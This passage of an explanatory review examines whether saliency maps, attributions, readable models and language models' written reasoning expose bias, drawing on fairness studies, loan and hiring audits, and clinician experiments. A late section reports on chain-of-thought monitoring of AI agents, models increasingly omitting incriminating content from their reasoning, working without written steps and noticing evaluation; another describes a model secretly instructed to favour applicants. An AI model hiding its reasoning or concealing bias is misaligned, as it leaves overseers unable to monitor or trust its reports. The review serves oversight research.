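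The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it nearly as much when the network ignored it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the clean network's maps matched the ideal "tag only" map better than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the tag. One likely reason is that saliency maps tend to highlight edges (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*), and a printed tag has many edges.

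The unknown-fault scores are harder to interpret. For integrated gradients they are low, which is good by the researchers' own definition, yet the researchers conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. The scores alone don't prove this conclusion, but it is probably right. The engineer has only one network and no clean version to compare it with, and even two clean networks trained separately would presumably produce somewhat different maps.

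The blur defeated all the saliency methods, even when the researchers knew about it and looked for it.

They also tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses and illustrates with example images. When they chose the tag or the stripes as the concept, TCAV detected the fault and was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints that radiologists examine to judge bone age, the faulty and clean networks got similar scores.

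Another method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When a faulty network was given a tagged X-ray, more of the top-ranked images had tags. To find the fault this way, the engineer would have to pick a tagged X-ray and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some participants that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

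| Explanation shown | Not told: clean model | Not told: faulty model | Told: clean model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about the possible signals rejected the faulty model. The other results favor explanations slightly more than the researchers' summary suggests. Among people who had not been told about the signals, those with saliency maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point below the clean one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. A lukewarm rating of 3 might prompt someone to check a model again, but it wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty one.

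### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown fault. They first criticise the similarity scores. In a toy task with simple shapes, an ideal saliency map scored 1.000 on the known-fault measure and a map of random noise scored 0.965, so a high score can mean almost nothing, at least on images that simple.

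Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier, much as Mougan and colleagues' inspector guesses a person's group from a model's attributions.

1. Train 100 models with a planted fault and 100 without it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models, using new images.

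The researchers planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in two sets of computer-generated shapes. The ranges below cover these three faults. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (solid shapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

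The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on integrated gradients maps of the solid shapes, even for images that lacked the planted signal and belonged to a different class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that a person could have used to detect the fault.

This answers only part of the challenge. It shows that a planted fault changes a model's explanations in places where no one would think to look. But the researchers trained each classifier on 140 models they had already labelled as faulty or clean, then tested it on the same fault. Adebayo and colleagues' engineer has one model and no labels. If she could build 70 models that rely on a hospital tag, she would already suspect the tag, and she could far more easily add it to some X-rays and see whether her own model's answers changed. The answer would be much stronger if a classifier trained on squares and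 stripes could recognise a kind of fault that was absent from its training data.

### Watching a list of words

Wang and colleagues' study of hate-speech detectors is more encouraging. They tested 16 variants of common explanation methods on five language models that label online comments as toxic or harmless. They were looking for bias by race, gender and religion, so they listed words that identify a group, such as "black" or "Muslim".

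They measured how unfair each prediction was by swapping the group:

individual unfairness = |p(original comment) − average p(same comment about other groups)|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but 60% sure when the comment is about Christians and 64% sure when it is about Jews. The average of the last two is 62%, so the unfairness is 18 percentage points.

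For each explanation, they recorded the largest attribution given to any word on the list, ignoring its sign. They then calculated how well this figure tracked unfairness. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. These are some of the results for race:

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
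| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

BERT is an older, smaller model that the researchers trained for this task, and Qwen3-4B is a chatbot-style model that they only prompted. Even the best correlations for Qwen are weak, but a cruder use of the same information worked well. When the researchers flagged the half of Qwen's predictions with the largest gradients on listed words, swapping the group changed the flagged predictions by an average of 5.02 points and the rest by only 0.09, so the flags missed hardly any unfairness. Asking Qwen whether bias had influenced its predictions worked far worse. It answered yes in 86 of 4,000 cases, and those predictions were fairer on average than the others.

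An explanation's general faithfulness poorly predicted whether it would reveal bias. For BERT, a method called DecompX was the best at identifying the words that mattered to a prediction, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. A version of occlusion that ignores whether each word raises or lowers the model's score was bad at identifying those words, yet it had the highest correlation, 0.66. Standard tests of faithfulness cover every word in a comment, while detecting bias depends on only a few of them.

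Explanations worked less well for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked models by their average reliance on the listed words, but no explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping groups in a few hundred comments and measuring the unfairness directly. They suspect that training a model to be less biased also changes how its attributions behave, so scores from different models aren't comparable. Adebayo and colleagues' false alarms are consistent with this, since a clean network and a faulty one could give similar attributions to a tag.

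Explanations were more useful during training. The researchers penalised models for relying on the listed words:

training loss = error on the task + α × reliance on listed words

Raising α, which strengthens the penalty, consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in how often models missed toxic comments. In one test that used integrated gradients to measure BERT's reliance, the gap between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%. But the gap in how often BERT wrongly flagged harmless comments grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen with that gap in mind. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, worries more generally that checking whether a model uses features tied to a protected attribute resembles "fairness through unawareness", which hides the attribute but leaves proxies in place.

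### Why both studies can be right

Wang and colleagues knew which words to watch, whereas the engineer with the knee X-rays did not know about the tag. Allowing for that difference, the two studies largely agree. In both, attributions are useful when the signal is known and visible.

The word list doesn't have to be complete. Wang and colleagues measured reliance on only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", and detected gender bias about as well as with 222 words for each gender. But the list has to concern the right attribute. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that hate-speech detectors were biased against African-American English. A comment can be in that dialect without mentioning race, so a list of racial terms wouldn't reveal the problem, and the attributions would be scattered over ordinary words.

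They also ran a small study in which six people rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Some explanations helped, with correlations of up to 0.43 between the ratings and the measured unfairness. These people, too, knew what kind of bias to look for.

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) identified seven typical claims in the literature about how explanations promote fairness. In a workshop version, *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI* (2023), they urge researchers to specify which kind of method helps whom with which aspect of fairness. The claim that explanations reveal bias is too vague to be right or wrong. Researchers can test the more specific claim that gradients help an auditor who has a list of racial terms to flag unfair predictions, and Wang and colleagues' results support it.

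Newer methods are designed to draw up the list automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes recurring patterns that shouldn't matter to the task, each with a rule that a program can check. *UNMASK* then uses edited texts to test whether a classifier relies on each pattern. For image models, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how concepts inside a network feed into one another. It looks for concepts that the network uses to recognise a class but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased images, and it found examples for freight cars and hummingbirds without anyone inspecting the explanations.

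These methods reduce the need for a person to suspect a fault first, but they still need a standard for what should affect a decision. One uses a language model's judgement, and the other uses images that someone considers unbiased. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current methods of looking inside models, which often fail on data unlike the training data.

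### Why an explanation cannot certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard argue that even if an investigator checks every attribute anyone can think of and finds nothing, this can't prove that a decision process is fair.

Part of the argument is that many explanation methods only feed inputs to a model and read its outputs, and they can try only some of the possible inputs. A fair model and an unfair one could give the same outputs for every input tried and different outputs for others, so both would get the same explanations. Providers can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

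The other part concerns people. Popoola and Sheppard's standard of fairness compares the explanation a person gets with the one she would have got as a member of another group, but no dataset contains both. The invented lender scores applicants by the formula 40 + 20T − 30P, with a pass mark of 35. An applicant from group B with short tenure and a flagged postcode scores 10, but the data don't show whether she would have scored more as a member of group A.

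- If she lives in the area because she likes it, she would presumably have lived there anyway and scored 10.
- If landlords elsewhere turned her away because of her group, she might have had an ordinary postcode, scored 40 and got the loan.

The lender's records and every explanation of the refusal are the same in both cases, so we can tell the cases apart only by assuming something about why people live where they do. As Popoola and Sheppard say, observational data can't settle the matter without causal assumptions.

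The argument rules out using an explanation to certify that a model is fair, but an explanation can still uncover a fault. The argument also doesn't apply to every question about bias. For example, a paired-input test can show whether a name affects a hiring decision without a theory of how society works. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction in science, where an explanation of a model can suggest a hypothesis about the world but needs outside evidence to support it.

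Popoola and Sheppard think that readable models can do better than explanations added afterwards. Anyone can read the lender's formula and see how it treats every possible applicant, which solves the problem with the model. The problem with people remains, because the formula contains no information about the landlords.

### The case for using only readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. She says an explanation can't match an opaque model completely, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and nobody knows which cases those are.

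Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion may have been wrong. COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and a model that imitates its scores need not use the same features.

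This objection works best against explanations that imitate a model, which counterfactual explanations don't do. "With an ordinary postcode, she would have been approved" can be exactly true even if it leaves out other reasons.

Rudin's point about unsuspected faults is stronger. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. In a readable model, they would see that it was missing. A saliency map or a list of Shapley values covers only the features that a model has, so it wouldn't prompt a judge to think of a missing one. COMPAS also needs more than 130 items of information, which makes data-entry errors likely. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, about 73% of forms will contain an error.

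Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models revealed false assumptions about the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

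Pi replies that opaque models remain the norm and that readable ones are hard to design, because someone has to turn complex data into a small set of meaningful features. That is a serious obstacle for X-rays and free text, but less of one for records that already consist of such features. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) trained three models on 6,167 COMPAS records. The logistic regression was the most accurate at 74.5%, followed by a neural network at 73.8% and a random forest at 71.9%. They used default settings for two of the models, so careful tuning might change the order, but the result fits Rudin's claim.

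People can miss faults even in a readable model. In the same experiment, the logistic regression's weights made it obvious that being under 25 and being African American pushed people towards a "high risk" label. But Alikhademi and colleagues warn that a reader could still easily overlook proxies, unbalanced data and mistakes made while preparing the records. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people struggled to spot a house-price model's errors even when they could see its weights. Someone inspecting a readable model can see every feature, which the engineer with the knee X-rays could not, but they still have to recognise that something is wrong.

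## Do AI systems' own stated reasons reveal their biases?

Many language models write out a chain of thought in ordinary sentences before they answer. This seems easier to read than a table of weights, and an investigator could search it for signs of bias.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's stated reasons did not reveal its bias. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. The versions differed only in his ethnicity. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. The reasoning quoted for each decision is about money,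 and either version would look sensible on its own.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the chain of thought does influence the decision that follows. But the application influences the chain of thought, and a word like "Caucasian" in the application can make the reasoning more suspicious without being mentioned in it. The suspicion contributes to the refusal, but the reader can't see what prompted it, so the reasoning is not a faithful account of what produced the decision.

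### Hints that models use but don't mention

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's stated reasons can omit what biased its answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A), and in another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models argued plausibly for the wrong answers while almost never mentioning the cue. On questions about social stereotypes, they justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

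Anthropic tested the same idea in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using newer models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. In an experiment that Arcuschin and colleagues discuss, Chua and Evans (2025) got a more hopeful result. The reasoning models they tested mentioned a planted cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models.

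Planted hints are useful because the researcher knows what changed the answer. But a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" is a separate statement that a model can easily refer to. A first name or a clumsy sentence in a loan application stands out less, and models may be worse at reporting its influence.

### A search for unverbalized biases

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unverbalized biases like those Karvonen and Marks had found in hiring. Arcuschin's team automated the choice of which attributes to test, which Karvonen and Marks had made themselves.

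1. They sort a set of applications into ten groups of similar ones and take three from each.
2. They show these 30 to a language model, OpenAI's o3, and ask which attributes might sway a biased person. This model never sees the decisions of the model under test.
3. For each proposed attribute, another model writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A further model rejects attributes whose paired versions differ in other ways too.
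4. They run the model under test on the original applications and drop any attribute that it already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
5. They run it on both versions of each application and pick out the pairs where the decision flipped.
6. A language model checks the reasoning in those pairs. If it cites the attribute more than 30% of the time, they drop the attribute.
7. They report the remaining attributes that shift decisions by more than chance can explain.

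Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact does, for example by writing that religion is "not a factor".

The 30% threshold is a compromise. A threshold of zero would let one stray mention, or one mistake by the checking model, clear an attribute of suspicion. The exact figure matters less because models tended to cite an attribute either most of the time or hardly ever. Only about 8% of the attributes checked at step 6 were cited between 20% and 40% of the time.

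### Counting the flipped decisions

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse an application one day and approve the same one the next. Some flips would therefore occur even if the attribute made no difference, but they should go in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test checks whether they do. Let n₊ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the attribute, and n₋ the number in which it accepts only the other version. The test statistic is

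χ² = (n₊ − n₋)² / (n₊ + n₋)

The χ² calculation leaves out pairs that received the same decision in both versions. If the attribute has no effect, χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

In one test, Arcuschin and colleagues varied a sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. Since 3.7% of 2,500 is 92.5, that is a net shift of 92 or 93 decisions. More decisions than that flipped, because some went the other way. The researchers give the probability of such a result arising by chance as about one in a million. Working backwards through the formula, that implies roughly 350 flips, perhaps 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against:

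χ² = (221 − 129)² / 350 ≈ 24.2

Yet only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. The rest gave other reasons. In the researchers' example, the applicant had the same debts and income in both versions, but the model treated the debts as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

A single pair of contradictory responses, such as the janitor's, might be chance, since 129 flips went in the opposite direction. The evidence of bias is the imbalance across all the pairs, which was strong for ethnicity. Claude approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often over 1,490 applications and cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the relevant responses.

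Testing many attributes also risks false alarms. If someone tests 100 attributes that have no effect, with a 5% chance of error each time, about five will look like biases. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of attributes (the Bonferroni correction), so with 100 attributes the threshold for each is 0.05%. They also test in stages and demand stronger evidence in the early ones. After a quarter of the applications, a result must be twice as many standard errors from zero as at the end. They stop testing attributes that have almost no chance of reaching significance. Together, these two rules cut the cost by about a third.

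The paper reports 52 biases and gives a 95% confidence interval for each. A third of these intervals include zero, mostly because of the choice of formula. The formula treats the two sets of decisions as if they came from unrelated applicants, which makes the intervals wider than if it had used the pairing. For religion, it gives a range of 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a formula that used the pairs would give about 2.2 to 5.2.

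### Seven models and three kinds of decision

The researchers tested seven models on job applications, loans and university admissions. The table shows the unverbalized biases they found, in percentage points. A range covers the results from several versions of the same test, such as one that changed a name and another that changed a pronoun.

| Model | Hiring favours | Loans favour | Admissions favour |
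|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black candidates 3.3 | Women 2.1, good English 3.5, formal tone 3.3 | Minorities 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Good English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | Minorities 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.7–2.8, good English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women 2.8–3.0, Black candidates 2.8–3.4 | Women 1.5–1.7 | Women 2.6–2.7, minorities 2.6–2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black candidates 2.7–3.1 | Women 2.1 | None found |
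| QwQ-32B | Women 3.1–3.7, Black candidates 3.5–5.1, Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2, minorities 2.0–2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 2.8–5.1, Black candidates 3.0–3.7 | Ethnic minorities 3.7–6.0, minority religions 3.7 | Minorities 4.6 |

Every shift by sex favoured women, and every shift by race or ethnicity favoured minorities. This agrees with what Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this, and their hiring test covered only software engineering.

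The preferences for good English, formal writing and Spanish are a more interesting test of the method, because a standard audit by race and sex would have missed them. The Spanish result is hard to interpret, though, because the job description didn't ask for any language. The model might have been rewarding a useful skill or responding to a sign of ethnicity. In a follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were responding to ethnicity, but each comparison used only 200 résumés and none of the results passed the full procedure. The follow-up also left out QwQ-32B, the one model in which the researchers had found an unverbalized preference for Spanish.

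An attribute that is missing from a model's row may still have affected its decisions. In 83% of the cases where the researchers reported no effect for a model, they had set the attribute aside because the model cited it. The test also misses small shifts. With 1,600 applications and a typical corrected threshold, it has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 4.6 points if a fifth of the decisions flip. Most of the reported biases are smaller than that, so the test probably missed others of similar size.

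### What the reasoning does mention

In the loan task, the written reasons regularly cited most of the attributes found to shift decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary chat model built from the same base. They found 107 attributes that significantly shifted the chat model's decisions, and its reasoning regularly cited 104 of them. QwQ-32B's reasoning regularly cited 96 of the 99 attributes that significantly shifted its decisions.

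Attributes with large effects were especially likely to appear in the models' stated reasoning. In hiring, candidates who lived near the job had a 20-point advantage, and those who showed a willingness to learn had an 18-point advantage. The reasoning cited these attributes in every flipped decision that the researchers checked. The attributes missing from the reasoning had smaller effects, but they included ethnicity, sex and religion, which an auditor would particularly want to know about.

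Whether a model cites an attribute also depends on the task. Good English gave job applicants an advantage of 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. In the loan task, Gemma 3 12B cited it in 1% of the relevant responses. An employer might defend a preference for good English more easily than a lender, who would have to explain what grammar has to do with repayment. The test can't show whether the models were hiding the influence of good English in the loan task or just leaving it out.

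The comparison with QwQ-32B also complicates Chua and Evans's hopeful result. Training a model to reason at length made it no more likely to cite what had shifted its decisions, and both models had three unverbalized biases. The reasoning model favoured women, and the chat model favoured a formal tone. The comparison covered only one pair of models on one task, but it suggests that a model that is good at reporting planted cues may not be as good at reporting biases it picked up in training.

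### Testing the search with planted biases

To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour applicants with a certain attribute. They told it to keep this rule secret in 40 tests and to state it openly in another 40. The method found 34 of the secret biases (85%) and correctly left out all 40 open ones. The other six secret biases also shifted decisions, but the method missed them because the checking model mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for an admission of bias.

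This is a good result, but the test was easy. The secret instructions told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and reject the opposite kind, whereas the natural biases moved decisions by a few points. The researchers also chose the planted attributes from those the method had already proposed, so the 85% doesn't show how often it would fail to propose a relevant attribute. The method relies on a language model instead of a person to choose what to look for. Its list of attributes comes from the model's guesses about 30 applications, so it will miss any bias the model doesn't propose unless a person adds the attribute by hand.

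Running the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B gave the researchers a fair idea of how stable the findings are. They found biases in favor of women in all five runs, good English and formal tone in four, and ethnic minorities in two. They never found a bias in one run and its opposite in another.

In a separate check, the researchers took four attributes they had flagged in hiring and five they hadn't, rewrote the paired résumés three times and ran them all on Gemma 3 12B. The flagged attributes shifted decisions by an average of 1.6 points and the unflagged ones by 2.0. Some of the unflagged attributes, such as a willingness to relocate, could be reasonable grounds for an interview. But the fact that an attribute wasn't flagged is only weak evidence that it has no effect.

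### Edits that change too much

The model that writes the paired versions can change more than the detail being tested. One pair was meant to differ only in tone. In the casual version, the applicant wanted $73,937 to "take a nice vacation, just relax and have some great times", and Gemma 3 27B refused the loan. In the formal version, he wanted a "much-needed vacation" that would let his family recharge, and Gemma approved it. The formal version also added a family and a need for rest, so the pair can't show that tone alone changed the decision.

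The researchers had a language model screen for such problems, and it removed 42% of the candidate attributes. Some confounded pairs still got through, and the screening may have removed good attributes. The name and pronoun changes are less prone to confounding because they leave the rest of a résumé unchanged.

The check on the reasoning also makes mistakes. On 100 sample responses, the checking model's verdicts matched the researchers' own 84% of the time, and its errors tended to be reports of citations that weren't there. This makes the reported biases more trustworthy, but the method discards some real ones. The check can also miss an indirect mention, where the reasoning cites a proxy instead of the group. For example, reasoning that praises a candidate's work for an organisation with mostly Black members has in a sense mentioned race.

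Even a clear result doesn't establish discrimination, because the attribute may be a legitimate reason that the model didn't write down. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgment to the user.

### Why Grok looks cleaner than it may be

Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unverbalized biases across the three tasks, and none in admissions, partly because it mentions demographics so often. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related attribute in 6% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 67.5% for Grok. In one note, Grok inferred from the name Shanice that a candidate probably belonged to an underrepresented minority.

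The method excludes any attribute that a model cites in more than 30% of its responses, regardless of how much the attribute affects the model's decisions. In admissions, this removed 87% of the attributes proposed for Grok before the researchers had measured any shift in its decisions. The "None found" in Grok's row therefore means only that they found no hidden bias, and Grok's decisions might still depend on race as much as another model's, or more.

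Openness is still useful. In admissions, Grok wrote that an applicant's background "adds diversity value". A reader would know that race had counted in the applicant's favour and could ask whether it should have. In the loan task, however, Grok wrote that demographic details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts this as citing the attribute, so it would drop the attribute even if Grok's decisions shifted. If they did shift, the assurance would be false and could mislead an auditor more than silence would.

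Some of the evidence favours Grok. The researchers ruled out 27 of the 30 biases they had found in the other six models, 10 because Grok mentioned the attribute and 17 because the shift was not significant. In those 17 cases, Grok may really differ from the other models, or its shifts may be too small to detect. Researchers would have to run the paired applications for every attribute, including the ones Grok mentions, and compare the sizes of the shifts with those of other models to find out whether Grok is fairer.

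### Written reasoning at the end of 2026

Companies also use chains of thought to oversee AI agents, usually by having another model read them for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than watching only what a model does. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it was imperfect and might not last.

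The warning now looks justified. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

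One of these properties is the need to write things down. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. No earlier model had managed more than about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside test on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same testers had predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

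Models have also become better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' difficulty in doing this as a safeguard. Later that year, OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra said the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that the model's reasoning was often shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. AISI found that recent models still struggled to keep something out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words. Its tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out unprompted.

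OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how much models could do without written reasoning and how well they could control what they wrote. Models that had become better at predicting text during initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Developers can't easily avoid this, because better text prediction is a central aim of initial training.

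These studies are about sabotage, cheating and escaping from test environments, not biased decisions. The failure of written reasoning to reveal bias is probably an older problem, because a model may need to write out its working to solve a hard maths problem but has never needed to do so to react to a name on a loan application. The newer findings matter to an auditor mainly because there may be less reasoning to read and because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. A paired-input test assumes that a model treats invented applicants as it would real ones, and that assumption may become less safe.

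Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and monitoring improved in all three. It is less clear whether this would expose an unverbalized bias. The model's reasoning about the janitor's loan left out his ethnicity, but it was already informative about the decision, since anyone who read the suspicions about his income could have predicted the refusal.

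## Do people who are shown explanations notice bias?

Claude's reasoning about the janitor never mentioned his ethnicity, so nobody could have spotted the bias by reading it. When an explanation does name the feature at fault, the result depends on the reader. Many systems only recommend a decision, and a doctor, recruiter or loan officer then accepts or overrides the advice. Researchers have measured three effects that explanations might have on these people:

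- They judge the system unfair.
- They override its biased or mistaken advice.
- Their decisions become fairer overall, for example because they make mistakes about women and men equally often.

It would be natural to expect each of these to lead to the next, but in experiments they often come apart.

### Judging a system unfair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They compared four styles of explanation. Some described the whole model, for example by showing how much each feature counts, and others described a single prediction. Counterfactual explanations, which showed people that changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction, were best at exposing unfair cases. But they worked only on people who already thought using race was unfair. Descriptions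 of the whole model made it seem fairer to people who trusted machine learning.

An explanation can also make a system look fair just by being long. *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023) found that people rated a system more favourably the more information they got about it, and warned that a dishonest designer could exploit this.

### Gendered words in biographies

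*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) measured all three effects in one experiment. The researchers showed 600 lay people 14 short online biographies, asked whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and paid a small bonus for each right answer. An AI model recommended an answer for each biography. Its only errors were mistaking three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

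One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", highlighted by LIME. A third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". The highlights came from two real models that had different vocabularies but made the same 14 recommendations.

People who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 for those who saw job-related words. They also overrode the AI more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* Across both groups, people who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overrode 31%.

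The extra overrides reversed correct recommendations as well as mistaken ones. People were right 59% of the time without explanations, 58% when explanations highlighted gendered words and 57% when they highlighted job-related words. These differences could be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have made people right 57% of the time.

Whether the decisions became fairer depends on the definition of fairness. Without explanations, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7, because people made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

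A gap can shrink like this even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. Suppose someone ignores the biographies and overrides 40% of the recommendations at random. On average they will mistake 55% of the women professors for teachers and 40% of the men, a gap of 15 points. If they override 45% instead, the gap falls to 7.5 points, while their accuracy falls from 51.4% to 50.7%. Tossing a coin for every biography would close the gap. The real participants did better, correcting more mistakes than they introduced, but explanations didn't improve that ratio. If employers use such labels to decide who sees a job advert, highlighting gendered words would spread the mistakes more evenly between women and men without reducing them.

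### Clinicians and a model that judged by age

Clinicians know where pneumonia appears on an X-ray, so they should be harder to mislead than lay people sorting biographies. In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Each clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure, using the patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. They did the first two cases alone and the next six with predictions from an AI model. The Hospitalist, a medical publication, reports that 226 of the clinicians also got explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps, a kind of saliency map.

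The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the 73% that clinicians achieved on their own.

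| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of lost accuracy, and Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that this gain was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that patients didn't have.

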